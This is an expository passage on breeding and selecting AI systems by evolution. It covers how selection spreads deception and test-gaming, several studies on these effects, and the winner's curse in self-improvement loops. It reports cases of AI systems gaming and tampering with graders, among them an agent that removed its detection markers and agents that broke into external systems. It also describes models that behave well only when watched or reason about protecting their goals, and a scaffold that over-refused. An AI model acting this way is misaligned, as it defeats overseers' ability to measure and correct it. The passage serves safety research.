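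The statistician Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that average fitness cannot fall if copying is perfect. When the trait in Price's equation is fitness, the covariance term becomes the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, which is never negative. The four model lines left 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies, with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5. If every copy reproduced at its parent's rate, the next generation would leave an average of 1.5 copies.

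Imperfect copying can undo this even in ordinary biology. Organisms at a tall, narrow peak of fitness lose many descendants to harmful mutations, while those on a lower, broader peak can mutate and remain nearly as fit. Harris gives a formula for the growth rate at such a peak. With two traits, a peak of height 10 that is as wide as a typical mutation produces 3.8-fold growth per generation. A peak of height 6 that is ten times as wide produces 5.4-fold growth, so the population there outgrows the other. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. By the same logic, selectors might do better with a fairly honest model whose honesty survives retraining than with a very honest one that loses its honesty when retrained.

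Self-designed successors can differ from their parents far more than mutants do, so Harris represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree. Each program has a fitness and a set of possible successors, each with its own probability, and the process never returns to an earlier program.

Long-run success in this tree depends on a program's lineage exponent, the average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation. The average is geometric because growth compounds, so a lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 grows as fast in the long run as one whose mean fitness is always 2.

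A program with high fitness can have a low lineage exponent. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's lineage is ahead by 3 to 2 after one generation, but behind by 3 to 4 after two and by 3 to 1,024 after ten. The lineage exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B. Selectors who judged the programs by their first generation would have wrongly preferred A.

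Harris proves that a descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects its best line of descendants. For a given fitness function, the first program therefore limits the long-run growth of all its descendants. Later selection can only find the best branches among those already possible from that program.

The highest exponent in the tree does not guarantee that fitness rises, because each program's only possible successor may be less fit. Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper bound and a condition called η-locking holds. Under η-locking, every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as its parent and produces only further locked copies.

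The proof compares the growth rates of two groups of programs. Suppose η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2. The first group contains all locked programs with a fitness above 1.9, and the second contains every other program. At least a tenth of the descendants of unlocked programs with a fitness above 1.9 move to the first group, so the part that stays in the second group grows at most 1.8-fold per generation. All other programs in the second group have a fitness of 1.9 or less, so the group as a whole grows at most 1.9-fold. A locked program with a fitness of 1.95 loses no descendants to the second group, so its line outgrows that group and the first group takes over. The same argument works with thresholds closer and closer to 2.

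Under a weaker condition, each program has a chance of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself, but the successor need not be locked. Average fitness can then go up and down forever. Harris proves only that its long-run geometric average will be at least η times the highest reachable fitness, which is 0.2 in this example.

When fitness has an upper bound, locked programs eventually make up almost the whole population. This is useful as long as the selection criterion is right, but if selectors revise it, they might find few programs left that can still change.

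Without the upper bound on fitness, newer programs can keep displacing the locked ones. Harris describes a line in which each program is so much fitter than its predecessors that its descendants come to dominate the population. Suppose 10% of those descendants are locked copies, 10% are the next and still fitter program, and 80% have zero fitness. Average fitness then grows without limit, even though about four in five programs are useless at any time. Humans allocate the computing power in this model, so they could create an upper bound by limiting how much any program's descendants receive.

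Even when fitness converges, people may not get what they want. Harris shows that the expected benefit to humans also converges, to its level at the highest fitness, if benefit varies continuously with fitness and cannot be infinitely bad. The result does not cover cases where a single bad program can cause unlimited harm, because convergence means only that almost all programs are near the highest fitness, and the few that remain could still do enormous harm.

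### Why rewarded deception spreads

Harris uses the convergence result to study deception. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from ability and one from deceiving human evaluators, and that descendants inherit the two traits independently. Deceptive programs are then no better or worse than others at designing capable successors.

If ability can contribute up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 3, the maximum fitness is 13. Under locking, average fitness approaches 13. Once it reaches 12.9, deception must contribute at least 2.9 on average, because ability cannot contribute more than 10. Evolution therefore pushes both traits to their maximum, even though the evaluators wanted only ability. Reducing how much deception can contribute does not change this, unless its contribution falls to zero.

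The proof assumes that a program can have both traits in full. If deceiving evaluators took resources away from useful work, the most capable programs could not also be the most deceptive, and the outcome would depend on which trait selection favored more. Harris provisionally advises allocating computing power by automated measures instead of human judgment. Programs could still exploit flaws in those measures, but they would gain nothing from deceiving people.

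Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or change how they design successors in response to humans or to one another. They cannot merge or reuse parts of other systems, although AI developers do both. The model also tracks expected population shares, so it leaves out sampling drift. In a real population of ten lines, the best locked copy could disappear by chance before it spread.

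### What selectors choose

By choosing how many copies each system leaves, selectors determine how strongly they select on the trait they measure and how many parents contribute to the next generation. The number of parents sets the size of sampling drift. Selectors do not directly choose a trait's heritability, its correlations with other traits or the changes that happen in copying. Those depend on how developers build and train the systems and, in Harris's model, on what the systems propose.

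Developers can still influence some of these things. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model shows an unwanted trait, although this works only for traits that somebody has thought to measure. Developers can also copy weights exactly, which prevents copying bias but produces no new variants to select from.

Strong selection can hide copying bias. Animal breeders deal with this by keeping an unselected control line. AI developers could similarly put every model line through the usual retraining and keep one copy of each. The covariance would then be zero, and no line would be lost by chance. For the four lines scored for honesty, average honesty would fall from 0.50 to 0.45, and the developer would see the loss that a gain of 0.10 had hidden.

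## Writing the selection criterion

If selectors score models only for honesty, the models may become less tactful without the selectors noticing. Selectors can prevent this by adding tact to the criterion, but honesty then improves more slowly.

### One trait or several

In the earlier example, keeping the top 20% of models ranked on honesty alone raised honesty by 5.6 points and lowered tact by 2.8. If the measured scores have the same correlation of −0.5 as the inherited traits, keeping the top 20% ranked on the sum of the two scores raises both honesty and tact by 2.8 points.

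If the traits were unrelated, selecting on the sum would raise each by 4.0 points. With n unrelated traits of equal weight, each improves 1/√n times as fast as it would if selected alone, so a criterion with 25 traits would improve each a fifth as fast. Selectors therefore have a reason to keep the list short and to add a trait only if they would mind losing it.

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) selected for both safety and capability in scaffolds, which are programs that organize how one or more language models work on a problem. Starting from seven hand-designed scaffolds, a Claude model wrote ten new ones in each of 20 generations by altering one parent's code or combining two parents. The procedure grouped similar scaffolds and drew the next parents from each group's Pareto front. A scaffold is on the front if no other in its group beats it on one test while at least matching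 it on the other. Both very safe and very capable scaffolds can become parents under this rule, so nobody has to decide how to weigh safety against capability.

A language model scored safety by judging answers to harmful requests against yes/no questions based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Rosser and Foerster ran the procedure three times, each with a different capability test. The table compares the highest score any starting scaffold reached on each measure with the scores of the evolved scaffold that was best overall.

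| Capability test | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 78.0 → 62.0 | 40.8 → 86.0 | 87.2 → 83.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.6 → 84.0 | 40.8 → 84.4 | 87.2 → 76.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 32.4 → 36.8 | 40.8 → 49.2 | 87.2 → 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4%, but two runs more than doubled the safety score and the third raised it by only a fifth. In the reading run, the safe scaffold scored 16 points lower on reading than the best starting scaffold. The most capable scaffold from that run scored 79.0 on reading but only 46.4 on safety.

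The science run also produced a scaffold that scored 95.2 on safety, largely by refusing to answer. Its helpfulness score was 49.6, 43% below that of the best starting scaffold. Rosser and Foerster noticed this because they measured helpfulness separately, and they excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best ones.

The same procedure can breed unsafe systems. When Rosser and Foerster reversed the safety score and kept selecting for reading ability, scaffolds that were easier to attack emerged as capability improved.

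### Weights or limits

A Pareto front leaves selectors with many candidates and no rule for choosing among them. They can rank the candidates by a weighted sum of their traits, as dairy breeders rank bulls, or set limits and discard any candidate that fails one. A weighted sum lets a large gain in one trait make up for a small loss in another. Limits prevent this, which is an advantage when the trait at risk is safety.

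In *MOAE*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether selectors should fix the weights before they know what trade-offs are available. They evolved the instructions of trip-planning agents, trying seven candidates per request. One method chose parents by an equally weighted sum of task performance, safety and the quality of the steps taken. The other kept every candidate on the Pareto front. At the end, both methods discarded candidates that did worse than the original agent on the task or safety.

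With Google's Gemma model, keeping the whole front gave a task score of 0.844, against 0.792 for the weighted sum, at almost the same safety risk (0.208 and 0.207). The lowest-risk candidates on the front had an average risk of 0.063, but their task score was 0.650, below the original agent's 0.748. Selectors who later decided that safety mattered more could pick those candidates without repeating the search. Jiang and colleagues tried only one set of weights, so a different set might have done as well as keeping the whole front.

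Limits can also protect capability. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) evolves the code around a model and accepts a version as a parent only if it still completes enough of its tasks, so a version cannot appear safer by failing at its work. But selectors have to put the limit on the right measure. A minimum helpfulness score would have excluded the AgentBreeder scaffold that refused to answer, but a minimum science score would not have, because the scaffold scored 31.2 in science, close to the best starting scaffold's 32.4.

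### When users reward the task 80% of the time

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents whose task sometimes conflicts with a rule of conduct, as when a user asks an assistant to send a document that may be confidential. In each generation of the paper's model, all copies of an agent face the same choice, and people then reward either completing the task or following the rule. Every copy that took the rewarded action leaves the same number of new copies, and the others leave none.

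Suppose people reward completing the task in 80% of generations and proper conduct in 20%. A single copy has the best chance of a reward if it always completes the task. But if every copy does that, the lineage dies out the first time people reward conduct, which happens after five generations on average. A mixed lineage survives because some of its copies take the rewarded action in every generation.

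The table follows lineages of 1,000 copies through four generations of selection on the task and one of selection on conduct. Each successful copy leaves two new ones.

| Share completing the task | After four task generations | After one conduct generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 10,498 | 2,100 |
| 80% | 6,554 | 2,621 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a share f of the copies completes the task and each successful copy leaves m new ones, the long-run growth rate is

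log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

A lineage grows fastest when f is 0.8, which matches the share of generations that reward the task, even though each copy in that lineage succeeds only 68% of the time.

The result depends on all copies sharing an outcome. If each copy had its own user who judged independently, a lineage would grow fastest by always completing the task. If the copies shared an outcome in half of the generations, the best share would be 88%.

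Absolute rules can arise in the same way. If people never reward sending a certain kind of document, the fastest-growing lineage never sends it.

### Why fixed weights fail at high stakes

A designer could instead give the agent fixed weights for the task and the rule. In the version that Brennan and colleagues study, the agent completes the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(aT − bC))

where T is how much is at stake in the task, C is how much is at stake in the rule, and a and b are the weights. They fitted the weights to 144 kinds of situation, in 60 of which people never rewarded the task. The best values were 2.18 for a and 2.98 for b.

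If C is 2.5 for a document that the agent should never send, the agent still sends it about 0.5% of the time when T is 1, 29% when T is 3 and 99.6% when T is 6. It therefore almost always sends the document when the request is urgent enough. Setting a to zero would prevent this, but the agent would then complete the task at most half the time, even when people nearly always want it done.

A weighted sum has the same problem. If a point of safety counts as much as two points of capability, a candidate that loses 20 points of safety still wins if it gains more than 40 points of capability. As capability rises over the generations, a weight that once protected safety may no longer be large enough.

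Brennan and colleagues prefer an agent that learns from experience how often people reward the task in each kind of situation. Its probability of completing the task is

(1 + k) / (2 + n)

where n is the number of times the situation has come up and k is the number of those times that people rewarded the task. After 139 cases in which they never did, the probability is 0.7%, however urgent the request. Learning takes time, though, and early on this agent can do worse than one with well-chosen fixed weights. More flexible scoring rules, with weights that depend on the situation, might also avoid the problem.

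### How later training undoes learned conduct

An agent that learns proper conduct can also unlearn it. Suppose an agent has met one kind of situation 100 times, and people always rewarded it for following the relevant rule. It now breaks that rule about 1% of the time. Developers then train it in a sandbox, a closed environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completes its task. After another 100 cases there, it breaks the rule half the time.

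Violations begin much earlier. An evaluator who checked one copy per case would probably see a violation within 12 cases. If the agent had 1,000 earlier cases of good conduct, it would take another 1,000 cases to reach the point of violating half the time, but a violation would still be likely within 37. The time to the first violation grows only with the square root of the number of earlier cases.

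Agents that give recent cases more weight are easier to corrupt. If each case moves the agent's probability 10% of the way toward the latest outcome, seven sandbox cases are enough to bring it to half, no matter how long the agent behaved well before.

Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks trained to predict which action people would reward. Networks that trained only on the newest case broke the rule more than 97% of the time after an average of 3.5 sandbox cases per situation. A network that kept retraining on its whole history broke it 12% of the time after 21 cases per situation. These networks are far simpler than language models, which may behave differently.

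Selectors who breed models for good conduct and then train them further for skill could lose that conduct. They could include examples of good conduct in the later training, and they should test for it again afterward. They also have to keep selecting for good conduct, because *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* finds that alignment established under human control gradually erodes if people stop favoring it.

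### When a prohibition is better

The learning agent's chance of breaking a rule never reaches zero. If people never reward the task, an agent with no earlier experience breaks the rule an average of 4.5 times in 139 cases. Designers can reduce that average to 0.014 by giving the agent a strong initial expectation, equivalent to 10,000 earlier cases of proper conduct. But if 100 copies are running, the chance that none of them breaks the rule is only 25%.

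Some chance of a violation may be acceptable if the only consequence is that people stop copying the agents that break the rule. Accepting that chance is unwise if one violation ends the whole deployment, for example because a regulator shuts it down. Only a prohibition, which makes the action unavailable, reduces the chance to zero.

A mistaken prohibition can do just as much harm. If people reward the task in 5% of these cases, a lineage that never completes it dies out after 20 cases on average. A strong expectation that the task will go unrewarded is little better. If an operator keeps 100 copies running, copies that start with this expectation have a 0.1% chance of surviving 139 cases, compared with 92% for copies that start with no experience. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend prohibiting an action only in situations where designers are sure that people will never want it.

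Selectors decide which agents to copy, so they can make mistaken prohibitions less damaging. They could keep an agent that refused a request even if the request turned out to be harmless. Brennan and colleagues show that if cautious agents keep some of their copies, always following the rule can be the best policy even when people occasionally reward the prohibited task.

A limit in the selection criterion is weaker than a prohibition, because it excludes only candidates that people catch breaking it. A model that broke a rule once in 10,000 cases would pass a 139-case test about 98.6% of the time.

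### The individual or the group

Selecting the best individuals can make a group worse. Suppose four peaceful hens in one cage lay 250 eggs each, or 1,000 in total. In another cage, an aggressive hen lays 280 but injures her three cage mates, who lay only 150 each, for a total of 730. A breeder who picks the best layer would pick the aggressive hen, but could get the peaceful hens by picking the best cage instead.

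In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), the geneticist William Muir reports an experiment with White Leghorn hens that began in 1982. Each family of hens, all daughters of one father, shared a cage, and Muir then kept or rejected the family as a group. An unselected control line of about the same size lived in single cages.

Yearly mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among control hens living alone. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days a year, and eggs per hen from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since the laying rate rose only from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days. Most of the improvement in survival happened by the third generation. Muir concluded that breeders might no longer need to trim the hens' beaks, a common way to limit injuries from pecking.

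The control line was unselected, so these results do not show how the same hens would have done under individual selection. The hens in each cage were also related, so selecting a cage meant selecting genes that its members shared. In a cage of unrelated hens, good and bad genes would have survived together more often. Copies of one AI model are more alike than sister hens, so selecting whole teams of copies might work well.

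Individual scores show which members contributed. Under a group score, whether a member survives depends on how well its team did, regardless of how useful that member was. Selectors also get only one result per group, however many members they have to run.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) combined the two levels in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They trained 50 agents on two games in which five players collect apples. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless some players leave the orchard to remove waste from the water supply, which earns them no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so none grow back if the players pick them all.

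Ordinary population-based training copied agents with high individual scores. With this method, the group ended up with nothing in Cleanup and about 400 apples in Harvest, the number players get by picking as fast as they can.

The researchers then added reward networks, small neural networks that turned all five players' recent scores into an extra reward for each agent. When each agent had its own reward network and selection still depended on the agent's own score, the networks mostly evolved to be selfish, and results were no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.

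The version that worked kept the reward networks in a separate population, and all five players in a game used the same reward network. Selection copied the networks that controlled the agents' actions based on individual scores, and copied the reward networks based on the group's total score. Agents then did about as well in both games as earlier agents with a hand-designed dislike of inequality. Pairing cooperators with other cooperators also worked, but it required a reliable signal of which agents were cooperative.

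In the game Cleanup, the evolved reward network simply rewarded agents for other players' success, while Harvest seemed to require something more complex. Selectors may not be able to work out such rewards in advance, which is a reason to set the criterion for the group and let the rewards evolve. But the agents had one another's exact scores, and real systems might have to rely on reports, which can be false.

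A group score also covers only the results that selectors include. If they score a team of AI systems only on its joint output, the criterion does not discourage the team's members from working together against their supervisors.

### People or programs as judges

Harris favors automated measures because human judgment gives an advantage to systems that deceive their evaluators. Brennan and colleagues want people to provide the rewards because their model defines good conduct as whatever people reward. A scorer that checks only task completion selects for agents that always complete the task, even if they break rules to do it.

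Each side leaves out the main problem that the other addresses. Harris's advice is useful only if selectors have an automated measure of what they want. Brennan and colleagues assume that people accurately see what agents did, and acknowledge that their model does not cover agents that manipulate their evaluators. So we cannot tell from either model which danger is greater.

Automated scoring has failed in practice. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents worked in separate environments on cybersecurity tasks that required capturing a "flag" from a target program. The agents found a shared software registry, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or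 tampering with the grading system, though they also recorded refusals and restraint. The case shows that agents may attack an automated grader, but not how they acquired this behavior.

An automated criterion can also reward deceiving people who are not judges. Hendrycks gives the example of Cicero, Meta's AI system for the board game Diplomacy, which would cooperate with a human player and then betray them. A program can determine who won without human judgment, but deceiving other players can still help a system win.

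Selectors could have programs score task performance and people score conduct. In Harris's model, this would not stop deception from spreading, because systems could still raise their total score by deceiving the people. Selectors might do better to use human judgment only to pass or fail candidates. Deception would then gain nothing for a system that would pass honestly, though it would still help one that would otherwise fail.

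### Which values a program can check

A program can check a value if people have agreed on a precise rule for it and the program has access to the relevant facts. Secure code is one example, because a program can test whether software works and whether known attacks succeed against it. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses secure code to study how evolution affects the safety of agents. Evolving the parts of an agent separately raised its combined score for working and secure code from 43.3 to 58.3. Rewriting the whole agent at once lowered the score to 35.0, because the new version overfit the tasks used in the search. Selectors therefore need tests that played no part in selection, even when a program can check the value.

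Programs can also check whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Jiang and colleagues reduced successful attacks on a Qwen agent from six in 64 to none. Programs can check some forms of honesty too, such as whether a model correctly reports that it knows an answer, if somebody has the right answer.

A program can check other values only in part. It can compare how a model treats two groups, but people have to decide which differences are unfair. It can check whether a recipient is on a document's access list, but not whether an emergency justifies an exception. Tact is even harder to check, because the same remark can be kind to one person and hurtful to another.

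AgentBreeder used yes/no questions to automate judgments about broader principles, but the answers still depended on a language model's judgment. The questions also covered only part of what people wanted. A polite refusal can pass a safety question because it contains nothing harmful, even when the user reasonably expected an answer. Selectors can add a question about unnecessary refusals, but someone must first decide which refusals count as unnecessary.

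## Testing candidates without rewarding those that only look good

Even with a well-written criterion, selectors usually see only test scores, and a candidate can score well without being good. It may have been lucky in the questions it got, or it may game the test, meaning that some trait raises its score without giving the selectors what they want.

When a candidate wins by luck, its descendants' scores fall back toward the average, as the breeder's equation predicts. But the descendants of a candidate that won by gaming the test inherit the trick and keep scoring high, so the selection seems to be working.

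### The best of ten

Suppose a developer tests ten candidates whose true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the test adds random error with the same standard deviation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is about 2.2 units. Only half of the variance in the scores comes from differences in true ability, so the winner's true lead is about 1.1 units.

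The winner is still the best choice, but its score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. With a hundred, the winner's measured lead is about 3.5 units and its true lead is 1.8.

A self-improving system repeats this choice many times. It proposes changes to itself, scores them on a small set of test items and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) proves that such a system can get steadily worse while measuring a gain at every step. Suppose every proposed change lowers true accuracy by one point, and each comparison with the current version has an independent random error of about five points. If the system tries four changes per round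 on fresh test items, at least one looks like an improvement in 89% of rounds. After twenty rounds, the system has lost about 18 points of true accuracy. With 25 times as many test items, the error would be about one point, but the system would still accept a harmful change in half the rounds.

Harmful proposals are common in practice. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. They tested the rewrites on 600 items that the models never used for selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did.

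The steady decline appeared in exploratory runs on the bank messages, but not in a larger study that Hu and Tang planned in advance. In that study, systems selecting on 16 items ended only 0.6 points below where they started, which is within the margin of error, while the scores they used for selection rose by 12.5 points. Performance may have held steady because the systems reused the same 16 items every round. A version that scores well on those items by luck is hard to beat, so the system rejects most later changes, good and bad.

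The most consistent finding was that systems overestimate their own progress. The table shows average gains in percentage points for two systems that started from a good instruction: a Qwen model improving itself and GEPA, the prompt-evolving method.

| System and task | Selection items | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, questions | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen, questions | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
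| Qwen, bank messages | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, bank messages | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, questions | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, questions | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

### Rules for accepting a change

An obvious response is to accept only gains that are large enough to be believable. For a single decision on fresh items with independent errors, statistical theory gives the right minimum:

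τ = −μ × e²/s²

where μ is the average true effect of a proposed change, e² is the variance of the test error and s² is the variance of the true effects. If the average change costs one point and the error variance is four times the true variance, selectors should require a measured gain of more than four points. If changes neither help nor harm on average, the minimum is zero, and accepting every measured gain is correct.

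Hu and Tang tested several acceptance rules over whole runs with 16 selection items, and none reliably beat accepting every measured gain. A rule based on this theory, with its values estimated from earlier runs, ended 2.1 points lower on average than accepting every gain. Choosing a candidate on half of the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower. Both differences could be due to chance. A standard significance test did much worse on the question-sorting task, where it missed 7.4 points of real gain with a small model and 12.3 with a larger one.

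The rules improved isolated decisions on fresh items, mainly by accepting fewer changes. But if reusing a test already makes a system reject most changes, an extra requirement mostly blocks real improvements.

### Gaming without intent

Adding more questions to a test reduces the effect of luck on the scores, but not the effect of gaming. Researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures have run into gaming for decades, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects their stories.

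In the early 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks, hoping they would learn to walk. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quickly enough to score well. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, had to fix a sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score.

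Charles Ofria's experiment comes closest to breeding AI systems for good conduct. Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, the system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

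Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to speed themselves up only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could speed up afterward. Ofria finally succeeded by measuring copying rates in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Ofria's test deleted mutant programs that showed the unwanted trait, so the survivors were those that had it but did not show it during the test. This happened even though the programs were unaware of being tested. Selectors who test AI systems for dishonesty could similarly end up with systems whose dishonesty does not show up in tests, even if no system ever intended to deceive them.

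### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are out of reach for practical AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They started with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files, and kept an archive of its descendants. Each round has five steps:

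1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many offspring lowers them, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

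The agents' language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the work, never changed. The agents also could not change how the system picked parents or kept the archive.

Testing was expensive, so agents went through SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects, in stages. Every agent got ten tasks, and those that could still edit code got 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive got another 140. This concentrates testing at the top of the ranking, where luck distorts the results most.

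After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. Among other changes, the agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of rewriting it and to make several attempts at a problem before choosing one. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. That gain is nearly a third smaller, which is the kind of gap the winner's curse would produce.

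Much of the gain was real, though. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, even though Polyglot had played no part in its selection. It also kept its advantage when it ran on a newer Claude model.

The system also did worse without the archive. When it always built on its latest working agent, one bad change held back everything after it. Two agents in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line early. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by a measure of an agent's whole lineage, which loosely resembles Harris's lineage exponent.

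### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the system on an honesty problem. After a long enough conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and its result. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

The agents' code attached special markers to the record of every real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent could score up to 2 points for having no such imitations and for using real tools throughout.

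Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating, after its lineage had tried measures such as deleting the fabricated passages. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original code. It had removed the markers the check relied on, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool results, but the check could no longer detect them.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they saw more cheating when they left it visible. But the check relied on markers in code that the agents could rewrite. Anyone who selected by score alone would have bred from the agent that cheated. The archive records every code change, so people can see how an agent got its score.

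### A simulation of repeated alignment testing

Eicher simulated what happens when selectors test for good values and breed from the winners over many generations. Each model in the simulation has a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a separate true value. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average of their test scores.

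In the relevant version, beliefs came from three clusters. Benign beliefs scored well and did good, neutral ones did little of either, and deceptive ones scored well and did harm. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final population on average. The other clusters overlapped with the deceptive region, so deceptive beliefs probably started above 10% and grew less than threefold. The test could not distinguish deceptive beliefs from benign ones, so both spread at the expense of the neutral ones.

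Eicher then compared several changes to the procedure with a separate baseline. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and average true value fell by 0.060. Evaluators who gradually got better at recognizing true value reduced the deceptive share by 0.044, but the models' test scores also fell. The best results came from combining both changes with mutation, which swaps some beliefs for new ones. The deceptive share fell by 0.087 and true value rose by 0.122, while test scores stayed about the same.

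The simulation's numbers are not estimates for real AI systems. The simulated beliefs are independent of one another and have fixed values, and the simulated models cannot recognize a test. Eicher did not try the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. Still, the result suggests that new questions are of limited use if the people writing them cannot tell good beliefs from convincing ones.

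### Systems that reason about the grader

Unlike Ofria's programs, current language models can work out that they are being tested. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that shares the developers' aims, so their scores don't distinguish them. When the grader has a flaw, the reward-seeking model scores higher and is selected.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. This is the study that found later versions of o3 siding more with the grader. The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other copy's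 documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used training instead of putting this information in the prompt because capable models may treat such a statement as a test and choose whatever looks good.

Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version could therefore look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it expected the grader to reward.

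To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. A model trained to cheat on tests was also more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original model. However, the o3 versions had received no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

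Models can also reason about how training will change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report noticing this in transcripts of routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. Although nothing in the tests mentioned training, the model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its output, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them, by behaving well until selection was over. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

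Awareness of a test can change its result a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that invited cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line about measuring agents' behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But selectors who compared the two versions only under the announced test would have thought the newer one cheated about an eighth as often as the older one, when without the announcement it cheated more than half as often.

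### What selectors can do, and what it costs

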